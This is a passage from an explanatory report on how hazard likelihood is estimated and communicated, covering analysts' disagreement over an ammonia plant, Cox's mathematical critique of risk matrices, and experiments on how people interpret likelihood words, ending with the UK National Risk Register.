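Even a single layer can be less reliable than it looks. Plants often install block valves on either side of a relief valve, and the relief valve is useless if either one is closed. Bridges and colleagues report that at several companies the relief valves had failure probabilities of 0.1 to 2%, but the chance that somebody had left a block valve closed was about 1 to 4%, despite tags marking it to stay open. The committee behind the Center's later guidelines therefore set the failure probability of this arrangement at 1 in 10 until a site demonstrates better performance or installs a more reliable way to keep the path open. With that value, the example again gives 1 in 1,000 a year.

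### Seven teams analyze one ammonia plant

The best evidence on how far analysts agree comes from ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from different countries analyzed the same ammonia storage facility. The teams included consultants, a regulator and a university. They received the same documents, could visit the site once and could ask its staff questions. Six teams estimated annual frequencies for the same eleven accidents.

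The teams' estimates differed by factors of up to about 25,000, partly because the teams interpreted the question differently. For one 10-inch pipe, they considered lengths from 10 to 900 meters, and one team assumed 20 hours of use a year while others assumed continuous use. The organizers then fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | After shared assumptions |
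|---|---|---|
| Rupture of the 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads trucks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads ships | 1,400 | 600 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Across all eleven accidents, the median ratio fell from about 150 to 44. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck arm. But in their figures, the estimates for the ship's arm and the truck's tank also differed by more than a factor of 100.

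The truck arm shows how more careful analysis can increase disagreement. One team divided the failure into four causes, including a truck that moves by accident and a badly connected flange. It found data for only one and guessed the other three, and the guesses made up most of the total. Without this team's result, the highest estimate would have been only 40 times the lowest. The project treated the team's figure as exceptionally pessimistic, but trucks do sometimes move during unloading, and nobody knew the true frequency.

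Agreement between teams can be misleading too. After the recalculation, three teams gave exactly the same frequency for a leak from an 8-inch pipe, about 9 in 10 million a year. A generic rate of 1 rupture per 10 million meter-years gives this figure for 10 meters of pipe in use 8,000 hours a year. Agreement between teams that use the same generic rate is not independent evidence that the rate is correct.

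The teams agreed more on the order of the accidents than on how likely each one was. According to Lauridsen and colleagues, all six rated the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely accident in the first round, and four rated an accident with the ship's unloading arm as the most likely. This supports using such estimates to decide what to fix first. But the order changed somewhat in the second round, when one team's estimate for the truck's tank rose more than 600-fold, making its rupture that team's fourth most likely accident.

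The seventh team counted how many independent failures an accident would require instead of estimating its frequency, and called accidents that needed more than three "highly improbable". It ranked some accidents very differently than the other teams did. It placed accidents involving the ship's arm, which had four barriers, among the least likely, and those involving the truck's tank, which had one or two, among the most likely. Four unreliable barriers can give less protection than one reliable one, so the number of safeguards is a poor guide to likelihood unless their failure probabilities are also known.

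Even these specialist teams understood "likely event" differently, and several changed their categories from project to project. "Catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank meant a sudden release of all its contents to some teams and damage to 40% of the roof to another.

### Where judgment goes wrong

According to Primatech's *Engineering Judgment and Expert Opinion in Hazard and Risk Analysis*, a study depends on opinion when the team decides which scenarios are credible, which controls count as safeguards and how likely each accident is. Baybutt warns that people underestimate the probability of events they have never experienced and overestimate the probability of those they have. This bias would make likelihood ratings for major accidents too low at a plant that has never had one. Primatech recommends appointing a devil's advocate, looking for contrary evidence and replacing opinion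 with data where possible, but gives no measurements of how much these steps help.

Forde and Stirrup add that some raters are inexperienced or have an agenda, and that two people will often rate the same scenario somewhat differently. Bridges and colleagues think the chemical industry tends to overestimate risk and buys safety systems it does not need. They acknowledge an important exception, the Buncefield explosion of December 2005, when a gasoline tank at a British fuel depot overflowed. Most analysts would have expected a serious but limited fire, so they would have rated the severity too low however they rated the likelihood.

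After Buncefield, British companies with similar tanks sent LOPA studies to the safety regulator. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, collected data from fifteen of these studies. The assumed probability that spilled fuel would ignite ranged from 0.03 to 0.9. Differences between the sites could explain part of this range, but companies seldom justified their figures. Only one study tested how much its conclusion depended on an uncertain input.

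*A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes errors in a later round of studies. One company had a second operator check the first operator's reading of a fuel gauge. It gave each operator a 1 in 1,000 chance of error and multiplied the two figures to get 1 in a million. But colleagues at the same site are likely to make related mistakes, and the regulator's specialists considered even 1 in 1,000 very low for one operator. Other studies counted a gauge's high-level alarm as protection against the failure of that same gauge. One engineer did not know where the company's error probabilities came from, only that the company had always used them.

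Analysts can also reach a target by adding factors to the calculation. In the reactor example, an analyst could argue that an operator is nearby only a tenth of the time and multiply by 0.1, which would meet the target exactly with no change to the plant. Bridges and colleagues would reject this if the alarm sends an operator to the reactor, because someone would then be there if it burst.

An analyst can also multiply by the time at risk, the fraction of the year in which the reaction is dangerous. This is legitimate only if the operators confirm that the cooling works before they start the dangerous phase, because it could have failed unnoticed earlier. If the plant runs 100 batches a year and a loss of cooling is dangerous for only two hours of each, the fraction is 200/8,760, which lowers the result to about 1 in 440,000 a year.

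### What supports the numbers

A company cannot rely on accident records to check a reactor-burst frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, because it would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a burst to show, with 95% confidence, that the frequency was no higher. Each part of the calculation is much easier to check. About 300 relief valve tests without a failure would support a failure probability of 1 in 100, and 29 successful drills would support 1 in 10 for the alarm response. A company with 100 similar valves could collect the valve data in three years of annual tests, whereas AI developers have few records of this kind.

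The tests must reflect actual conditions. A relief valve in clean gas is more reliable than one in acid, and manufacturers may test their equipment in ideal conditions. Chambers and Pearson therefore prefer records from the site or a similar one. Bridges and colleagues insist that a company use its own results when they are worse than a handbook's. They also report that most companies they deal with have no program for testing how people respond to alarms, so often nobody would have checked the failure probability of the alarm in the example.

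Engineers can partly test independence as well. They can trace the pipes, sensors, power supplies and valves that each layer needs and look for any that two layers share. That would have revealed the shared pipe in the example. They can also check whether two layers rely on the same operator to respond. Shared management is harder to remove, because one maintenance department may look after every layer. If poor maintenance made the cooling, the alarm response and the valve each fail three times as often as assumed, the reactor would burst 27 times as often, or about once in 370 years.

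For this reason, Bridges and colleagues regard calculated risks below 1 in 10,000 a year as meaningless. They have little evidence for that exact limit, but errors by the people who run and maintain a plant can easily outweigh the equipment failures in such a calculation. They trust comparisons between possible safeguards more than the calculated risks. The reactor's target of 1 in 100,000 is below their limit, so a new shutdown system could make the reactor safer without anyone being able to show that it had met the target.

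## The mathematical case against risk matrices

A risk matrix could put accidents in the wrong order even if analysts estimated every frequency and severity perfectly. Cox showed this in 2008 by comparing a matrix's ratings with expected loss. Each risk is a point on a chart, with severity on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Its expected loss is severity times frequency. The matrix divides the chart into cells and colors each one green, yellow or red, for low, medium or high risk. Cox found that matrices distinguish few risks, put some in the wrong order, give poor guidance for spending and rely on ambiguous inputs.

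### How many pairs of hazards can a matrix rank?

According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, possibly less than 10%. A matrix with three equal steps on each axis illustrates what happens to the other pairs.

| Frequency | Severity 0 to 1/3 | Severity 1/3 to 2/3 | Severity 2/3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 to 1 | Green | Yellow | Red |
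| 1/3 to 2/3 | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0 to 1/3 | Green | Green | Green |

Suppose hazards are scattered evenly over the chart and someone picks two at random. In about 43% of pairs, both hazards have the same color, so the matrix cannot rank them. In about 12%, one is red and the other green. The red one is always the larger risk, because every red product is at least 4/9 and every green product is at most 1/3. The remaining 44% pair a yellow hazard with a red or green one. Yellow products run from 1/9 to 2/3, which overlaps both other colors' ranges, so the matrix could rank these pairs in the wrong order.

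"Unambiguously" is a demanding standard, though. With evenly scattered hazards, the colors give the right order in more than 97% of the pairs with one yellow hazard, but the user can't tell which pairs are the exceptions. In this case, the matrix fails mostly by giving hazards the same color, which leaves them unranked.

Real hazards are seldom spread evenly across a risk matrix. Many are either frequent and mild or rare and severe, so few land in the red cell. If 5% of hazards were red and 60% were green, only 6% of random pairs could be compared with certainty.

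### When a coin would do better

One of Cox's results concerns hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. Suppose a two-by-two matrix rates a risk High if its frequency and severity are both above 0.5, Low if both are below, and Medium otherwise. Suppose also that every hazard's frequency equals 0.75 minus its severity.

| Severity | Frequency | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
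| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |

Every hazard with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 gets a Low rating and has an expected loss between 0.125 and 0.141. All other hazards get a Medium rating and have an expected loss below 0.125, so whenever two hazards have different ratings, the matrix ranks them in the wrong order. This happens because the matrix gives the higher rating to any hazard with a high probability or a high severity, but expected loss is the product of the two, and two middling numbers have a larger product than a high and a low number with the same sum.

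If the severities are spread evenly along this line, 44% of random pairs have different ratings, and the other 56% tie. Someone who follows the ratings and flips a coin for the ties will pick the larger risk 28% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who flips a coin for every pair.

Julian Talbot, who defends risk matrices, objects that organizations rarely if ever use a two-by-two matrix. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested Cox's warning on a larger matrix. They rated twelve infections that blood transfusions can pass on, using criteria from Britain's National Health Service and frequencies mostly from Canadian blood donors. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition Cox had warned about.

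The ratings still put the real infections in the right order. Epstein-Barr virus had a medium rating and an expected loss of 90 on the researchers' scale, well above every infection with a low rating. To produce a reversal, Vatanpour and colleagues had to generate four hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these got medium ratings with expected losses of 0.21 and 0.5, while a common virus with a low rating had an expected loss of at least 3. The real data did show range compression, since the low rating covered expected losses from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. A dozen infections can't show how often reversals happen elsewhere, but they do show that a negative correlation doesn't guarantee a reversal.

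### Three conditions for an acceptable matrix

Cox also proposed three conditions that a matrix must meet to be acceptable. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains them and sketches the proofs.

1. Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell has a larger expected loss than every risk in a green cell.
2. Betweenness: a small increase in frequency and severity cannot move a risk straight from green to red.
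3. Consistent coloring: risks of equal size get the same color. No grid can fully achieve this, because the edges of the cells are straight and the curves that join risks of equal size bend across them. Cox therefore enforces the condition only for red and green. A cell is green, for instance, if it contains risks as small as those in other green cells and none as large as those in any red cell.

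These conditions leave little freedom. The first one means that a red cell cannot share an edge with a green cell. If they did share an edge, the curve of equal expected loss through the middle of that edge would slope downward and enter both cells. The green cell would then have points just above the curve and the red cell would have points just below it, so some green risks would be larger than some red ones.

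If the bottom-left cell is green, the first condition also means that no cell in the bottom row or left column can be red. Both axes start at zero, so every cell in that row and column includes risks with very small expected losses, smaller than those of some risks in the green cell.

It follows that a matrix needs at least three colors. The second condition rules out every two-by-two matrix, because its lowest and highest cells touch at the center. Together, the three conditions require the whole left column and bottom row to be green, and allow no red in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom. With equal steps, the coloring shown above is the only one that qualifies for a three-by-three matrix. A four-by-four matrix also has only one, with four red cells in the top-right corner, seven green cells along the left and bottom edges, and five yellow cells between them.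 Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, notes that a five-by-five matrix has two valid colorings.

The householder's matrix for icy steps fails the second condition. It rates a "possible" fall with minor injuries Low and a "likely" fall with serious injuries High, and the cells for these two outcomes touch at a corner. If a fall is nearly "likely" and the injury is nearly "serious", a small increase in both moves the rating from Low to High without passing through Medium.

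Meeting the conditions does help. When frequency equals 0.75 minus severity, the valid three-by-three matrix never puts two risks in the wrong order. It colors a risk yellow only if the severity is between about 0.33 and 0.42, and those are the largest risks on the line. But 80% of random pairs now tie. Ties are an improvement over wrong rankings if the user knows to look further when they occur.

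### Testing the Department of Energy's matrix

The Department of Energy's example matrix for nuclear facilities has numerical boundaries on both axes, so its ranks can be checked against expected dose (dose in rem multiplied by frequency per year). These four accidents all expose a member of the public.

| Accident | Dose (rem) | Frequency per year | Expected dose (rem per year) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
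| A | 25 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 0.00275 | I |
| B | 20 | 5 in 100 | 1 | II |
| C | 30 | 2 in 1 million | 0.00006 | II |
| D | 4 | 5 in 100 | 0.2 | III |

Accidents B and C have the same rank, although B's expected dose is about 17,000 times C's. Accident A ranks higher than B, although its expected dose is only about 1/360 of B's. Accident C ranks higher than D, although D's expected dose is more than 3,000 times C's.

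These errors arise because the steps on the two axes differ in size. A move from one likelihood category to the next can mean a hundredfold change in frequency, while the boundaries between the dose categories, at 5 and 25 rem, differ only by a factor of five. Yet moving a high-consequence, "unlikely" accident down one step on either axis lowers its rank from I to II.

The matrix does pass Cox's first test, because any accident with rank I has an expected dose of at least 0.0025 rem a year and any accident with rank IV has less than 0.0005. It also passes the second, because no rank I cell touches a rank IV cell. An analyst can therefore rely on the difference between ranks I and IV, but not between neighboring ranks. The errors matter less here than they would elsewhere, since the Department uses ranks for perspective and bases its safeguard requirements mainly on dose.

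### Is expected loss the right yardstick?

All these count as errors only if risk is measured by expected loss. As Wall argued, people may reasonably want to avoid a catastrophe more than its expected loss suggests, and a matrix can reflect that preference.

The Department, for example, gives the cell for the rarest severe accidents rank III instead of IV, the lowest rank. An accident of 100 rem with a frequency below 1 in a million a year has an expected dose below 0.0001 rem a year. Under Cox's third condition, the cell should therefore have rank IV, as long as no dose in it exceeds 2,500 rem. A reader especially concerned about severe accidents would call the higher rank sensible caution.

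Caution cannot explain the other results, because the doses are so similar. Accident B is 25,000 times as frequent as C, so rating them equally serious would mean treating 30 rem as 25,000 times as bad as 20 rem. Ranking A above B would mean treating 25 rem as more than 450 times as bad as 20 rem. No plausible aversion to catastrophe increases that sharply over 5 or 10 rem. These errors come from the placement of the category boundaries.

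Squaring the severity before multiplying it by the frequency, to give bad outcomes more weight, solves only part of the problem in Cox's two-by-two example. The hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 then scores 0.054, so it deserves its higher rating over the hazard with a severity of 0.3, which scores about 0.04. But the mild, frequent hazard with a severity of 0.1 scores only 0.0065, which makes its Medium rating even harder to defend.

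Expected loss also depends on the severity numbers people assign. Vatanpour and colleagues gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and the TT virus, which they placed in the lowest severity category, a severity of 10. With their frequencies of 1 in a million for HIV and 3 in 10 for the TT virus, the expected loss from the TT virus is thirty times that from HIV. HIV would have the higher expected loss only if an infection were more than 300,000 times as bad as one with the TT virus, rather than the 10,000 times their severity numbers imply. Anyone who wants to use expected loss to correct a matrix first has to decide how much worse one outcome is than another.

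### What logarithmic axes can fix

Levine argues in *Improving risk matrices* (2012) that logarithmic axes remove some of the limitations of axes with equal steps and better separate hazards of very different sizes. Baybutt recommends logarithmic axes for chemical plants.

If expected loss is frequency times severity, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. On logarithmic axes, the curves of equal expected loss therefore become straight diagonal lines, and cells along the same diagonal cover the same range of expected losses. With tenfold steps on both axes, each cell covers a factor of 100. If every diagonal has its own rating, two risks with the same rating can differ in expected loss by at most a factor of 100, and a risk can outrank a larger one only if the larger one is no more than ten times its size. The Department of Energy's matrix has no such limits.

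Cox's theorem implies that if the likelihood axis starts at zero, the lowest likelihood category must be green even for the worst catastrophe. Logarithmic axes also avoid this problem. Their lowest category can have a lower limit above zero, in which case the proof no longer applies and a rare catastrophe can be red. Baybutt's matrix uses this design, and all cells on the same diagonal require the same risk reduction.

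These limits hold only if every category has both an upper and a lower boundary, and many matrices set no upper boundary on losses in the worst category. The limits also assume that analysts know the frequencies. When specialist teams analyzed the same ammonia plant from shared assumptions, their highest and lowest estimates for an accident typically differed by a factor of 44. That is more than the tenfold reversal that a well-designed logarithmic matrix could add. When estimates vary this much, improving them would do more good than improving the matrix further.

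Duijm's 2015 review of risk matrix design raises two problems that better axes would not solve. Ratings for single scenarios don't add up to a rating for an activity with many hazards, and a matrix designed for a whole company may not suit all of its parts.

### Scores that change the ranking

Turning the categories into scores creates further errors. Krisper, an engineer at Graz University of Technology, lists 24 problems with matrices, many of which come from doing arithmetic on ordinal scales. One example compares a plane that leaks 100 liters of oil every six months with a car that leaks half a liter every week. Multiplying impact by frequency gives the plane a score of 4 (4 × 1) and the car a score of 6 (2 × 3). The plane scores lower even though it leaks 200 liters a year, nearly eight times as much as the car. Krisper puts the car's leakage at about 100 liters a year, but half a liter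 a week is only 26.

An example from Cox, which Krisper retells, shows that a matrix without scores can produce the same error. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under the 1993 military standard, both would arguably count as "frequent". The small spills would be "negligible" and get a Medium rating, while the large one would be at least "marginal" and get a High rating.

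If every step on both the likelihood and severity scales stands for the same factor, the scores behave like logarithms, and adding them is a rough way of multiplying the quantities behind them. Krisper's claim that neither adding nor multiplying the scores has any mathematical foundation is too strong in this case, but multiplying them is still wrong. If each step is a factor of ten, an accident with likelihood 1 and severity 5 has the same expected loss as one with likelihood 3 and severity 3. Adding the scores gives 6 for both, but multiplying gives 5 for the first and 9 for the second, so it ranks rare catastrophes too low.

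That happened in a case from the oil industry. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 papers from the Society of Petroleum Engineers that recommended matrices as a best practice. They also reanalyzed a published example in which a drilling crew starts losing fluid into the rock. The three possible outcomes are severe fluid loss, trouble controlling the well, and a blowout.

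Each axis in this example had six levels, and a designer could number them with either 6 or 1 as the worst. Five of the 30 papers gave worse levels lower scores, and the rest gave them higher scores. The table shows the product of the two scores under each system. The expected losses use the middle of each cost range, except for the blowout, which is assumed to cost $50 million because its range has no upper limit.

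| Outcome | Chance | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid loss | 40% | $1.2 million | 20 (first priority) | 6 (second) |
| Well-control trouble | 10% | $1.25 million | 15 (second) | 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | $2.5 million | 12 (third) | 5 (first) |

Renumbering the levels so that 1 is worst instead of 6 moves the blowout from last place to first. Scores of a and b become 7 − a and 7 − b, and their product becomes 49 − 7(a + b) + ab. Well-control trouble and the blowout both have a + b = 8, so the one with the larger product under the first system also has the larger product under the second. But a larger product now means a lower priority, so the two swap places, as will any two outcomes with equal sums and different products. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them would have avoided the swap.

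The category boundaries matter as much as the numbering. Thomas and colleagues varied the factor by which each probability category's upper limit exceeded the one below, with 6 as the worst level. These are the scores that result from three nearly identical factors:

| Factor between categories | Severe fluid loss | Well-control trouble | Blowout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| 2.20 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
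| 2.25 | 24 | 20 | 18 |

Well-control trouble ranks first with a factor of 2.15, the blowout ties for first with 2.20, and the blowout ranks last with 2.25. The well is the same in all three cases, and nobody designing a matrix would have a reason to prefer one of these factors to another.

The top cost category in this example includes everything above $20 million. A blowout costing $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo disaster, would get the same severity score as one costing just over $20 million. Thomas and colleagues also show that a loss of $250 million with a 5% chance would be rated yellow, although its expected loss of $12.5 million exceeds that of every red example they give. Eight of the 30 papers had a matrix structured this way, and all 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules.

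Talbot replies that critics choose badly designed matrices and vague risks. Talbot argues that a blowout has many possible causes and consequences, so no method would work if it analyzed a blowout as a single risk. This objection has some merit, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their three outcomes may not be independent, because a blowout implies a loss of control. But describing the risks more precisely would not change the algebra, and the badly designed matrices came from papers that recommended them to other engineers.

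### Opposite ratings from the same numbers

Cox's remaining two criticisms concern the inputs to a matrix and how people use the results. Many accidents, like the slip on the icy steps, have no single correct severity, so two people can agree on every number and still rate the same accident differently.

A hazard's rating in a risk matrix can depend on which of its possible outcomes the analyst rates. Suppose a gas leak has a 1 in 200 chance of happening in a year. Most leaks harm nobody, but one in ten kills someone. In the Department of Defense's 2012 matrix, an analyst who rates the usual outcome would call it "occasional" and "negligible", which makes the risk Low. The annual chance of a fatal leak is 1 in 2,000, so an analyst who rates the worst outcome would call it "remote" and "catastrophic", which makes the risk Serious. Both analysts would rate a second hazard Medium if it had a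 1 in 200 annual chance of injuring someone badly enough to miss work. So the two analysts would disagree about which hazard to deal with first.

Uncertainty about likelihood causes a similar problem. As Krisper points out, a single category cannot record a judgment that spans several. Suppose an analyst thinks an accident probably has a frequency of 2 in a million a year, but sees a 10% chance that the team has misunderstood the process and that the true frequency is 1 in 100 a year. Based on the best guess, the accident is "extremely unlikely" on the Department of Energy's scale. The probability-weighted average is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is 500 times as high and falls in the "unlikely" category. Almost all of the expected harm comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong, and a rating based on the best guess leaves that out. The gap is likely to be widest for new technologies,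 where analysts have the most reason to doubt their models.

### Why a ranking is not a budget

A list of rated risks is not enough to set spending priorities, because a rating contains no information about how much a safeguard costs or how much it would achieve. Suppose that a company has $90,000. It could spend all of it on halving a red risk with an expected loss of $100,000 a year, or it could remove three yellow risks, each with an expected loss of $40,000 a year, for $30,000 each. A company that dealt with red risks first would choose the first option, which saves $50,000 a year, over the second, which saves $120,000.

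Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, shows that choosing safeguards in order of priority can fail when their benefits are uncertain and correlated. For example, a company might be able to afford only two of three safeguards. A and B would each prevent ten accidents if operators respond to a new alarm and none if they ignore it, and the two outcomes are equally likely. C would prevent four accidents in any case. The average benefits are 5, 5 and 4, so a ranking selects A and B, which together would prevent either twenty accidents or none. A and C would prevent either fourteen or four, an average of nine instead of ten. A company that wanted to avoid the worst case could reasonably choose A and C, but it could not tell from separate scores for each safeguard that A and B fail together. Cox recommends choosing the whole set of safeguards at once, as an investor chooses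 a portfolio.

The mathematical flaws in risk matrices are much better established than any harm they do to decisions in practice. Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve risk decisions, but they acknowledged that using one may be better than doing nothing, because it starts a discussion. Krisper proposed replacing matrices with numerical ranges and simulations, but accepted that these can also omit important factors and that years may pass before anyone learns whether an assessment was right.

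Weather services can more easily test their risk matrices, because forecasters can compare a season of warnings with the weather that followed. They use the matrices to turn the severity and likelihood of a storm into a warning level. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a framework for doing this coherently and a consistent way to evaluate the resulting warnings.

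## Experiments on how people read likelihood words and matrices

Cox's proofs assume that everyone who uses a matrix means the same thing by its categories. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes how American intelligence officers discovered in 1951 that they had agreed on a phrase without agreeing on its meaning. Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which supervised the drafting of the government's main intelligence forecasts. In March 1951, one of these forecasts described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility".

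A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65%, which jolted the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board what odds they had in mind when they approved the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. A member who thought the chance was 20% would hardly have approved "65%", so the members would have had to argue about the odds if the wording had included a number.

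Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first assigned probabilities to eleven likelihood phrases, but decided that intelligence data could not support such fine distinctions. Their final table had five levels, from "almost certainly not" at about 7% to "almost certain" at about 93%. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned modifiers such as "serious". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, replied that many readers take only a general impression from a forecast, however exact its wording. Kent deplored this but admitted it was true.

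Wark later surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asking them to choose a percentage, in steps of ten, for each of 41 expressions. Sixteen expressions met Wark's standard for consensus, which required at least 70% of the answers to fall within 10 percentage points of the most common one.

| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers' most common answer | Policy officers within 10 points |
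|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |

Ordinary words like "probably" did fairly well, but Kent's phrase and "possibly" did badly. The result for "possibly" is a concern for any matrix that uses "possible" as its middle category, like the one for the icy steps.

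Readers who agree on what "unlikely" means can still misread a scale that defines it differently. The Department of Energy's "unlikely" means at most 1 in 100 a year, so a reader who takes it to mean 20% would overstate the annual chance at least twentyfold. Wark's survey also cannot show how people understand words for very small probabilities, because its steps of ten percentage points leave almost no room to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in a million.

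### The climate panel's official ranges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, gave each of its likelihood terms an official range, as Kent had wanted, and published the ranges in a table in its reports. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers use those ranges.

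The researchers recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, four of which had been reworded to balance the terms. For each sentence, the volunteer estimated the probability that the likelihood word was meant to convey, along with the lowest and highest values it could have meant. One group had no guidance, and another could open the official table at any time by clicking a button. The remaining volunteers saw a numerical range next to the word in every sentence, either the official range or a narrower one.

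| Term | Official range | Median estimate without a printed range | Median estimate with a printed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without printed ranges, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Overall, 53% of these readers' estimates fell outside the official ranges. Printing the ranges reduced this to 41%, so it removed fewer than a quarter of the misreadings.

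The strangest result is in the last row of the table, where half of the readers gave an estimate of 17% or more despite seeing a range of 10% or less. Awkward wording may have contributed, since one of the three "very unlikely" sentences contained a double negative, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. Readers' opinions about climate change also explain little, because they had no consistent relationship with the estimates. Perhaps many readers paid little attention to the numbers.

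The button that opened the official table helped even less. For "very unlikely", 7.5% of readers with the button gave a lowest and highest value that both fell within the official range, compared with 4.6% of readers without guidance. This is a strict test, but the comparison matters for safety work because an analyst who defines the likelihood categories once, near the front of a long document, gives readers the equivalent of the button.

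Readers also mixed up the order of the terms, which is the minimum a verbal likelihood scale should convey. Among readers without printed ranges, 64% put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order, compared with 50% of those with printed ranges.

### How much do numbers help?

People outside Illinois misread the terms too. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people understood the panel's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of participants interpreted the language as the panel did, compared with 40% of those who received the numbers.

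The panel could change the official meanings to suit its readers instead of teaching readers the existing ones. Budescu and other researchers derived new ranges from how Americans in the study said they used the words, then tested these ranges on the Australian and British answers. About 40% of the answers matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. Part of the gain must come from widening the ranges, because Budescu considers the official ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" much too narrow. The approach also has little to offer a nuclear or chemical engineer, because no everyday phrase means 1 in 100,000, and none of the four terms in these experiments had an official upper limit below 10%.

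Institutions add to the confusion by defining the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" means 66 to 100% for the climate panel and 60 to 90% for NATO. "Very unlikely" means below 10% in a climate report but 5 to 20% in the guidelines for US intelligence analysts, so a 15% chance is "very unlikely" under the guidelines and "unlikely" in a climate report. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) used those guidelines in an experiment on 924 people.

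The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that individuals are generally consistent in how they use likelihood words but differ substantially from each other, although some studies dispute the consistency. If individuals are consistent, hazards can be ranked more safely from one analyst's ratings than from several analysts' merged ratings.

Patt and Schrag, cited by Budescu and colleagues, found that people interpret a likelihood word differently depending on the severity of the event. A risk matrix depends on keeping likelihood and severity separate, so if people read "unlikely" differently for a deadly accident than for a minor one, severity affects the rating twice, once on its own axis and once through the word. The volunteers in Illinois also gave "likely" higher values for a vaguely described event, the "most extreme" hot and cold nights, than for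 a specific rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways too, but the researchers sensibly advise authors to define an event precisely before attaching a probability to it.

Printed ranges can also make readers too confident. In the Illinois experiment, the researchers chose narrow ranges, 5 or 10 points wide, to see how people would react. Readers who saw them gave narrower ranges of their own. For "very unlikely", the gap between their lowest and highest values was 12 points, compared with 20 for readers who saw the official range, although the evidence about the climate was the same for both groups. Budescu and colleagues want authors to match the width of a range to the strength of the evidence, in which case this reaction is desirable. But an author with weak evidence could produce the same confidence by printing a narrow range.

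### Labels on the British risk register

The UK government published the current edition of its risk register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July. Defence Online (2026) reports that it adds seven risks, including interference in British democracy and several cyber threats, and describes AI as making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common.

In February 2026, the UK government received a parliamentary question about whether the next edition of its *National Risk Register* would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 edition refers to the challenges posed by AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The *National Risk Register* (2025) covers chronic risks in a separate section after the risk matrix.

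Sutherland and colleagues used the register's five likelihood ranges, with their fivefold steps, in two randomized online experiments. They wanted to know whether people notice that the steps are unequal, which a matrix numbered from 1 to 5 does not show. Suppose a flood wall would cut one town's chance of a flood from 30% to 10%, moving its risk from level 5 to level 4. A drainage scheme would cut another town's chance from 3% to 0.1%, moving its risk from level 3 to level 1. The drainage scheme lowers the risk by two levels and the wall by only one, but the wall reduces the chance of a flood by 20 percentage points and the drainage scheme by less than 3.

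The first experiment had 1,426 participants, chosen to match the British population by age and sex. Each participant saw hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats: an ordinary matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew toward the top right, or a short paragraph. Eight questions tested basic reading, such as which of two risks was more likely. In another 18, participants compared the sizes of risks or of reductions in risk.

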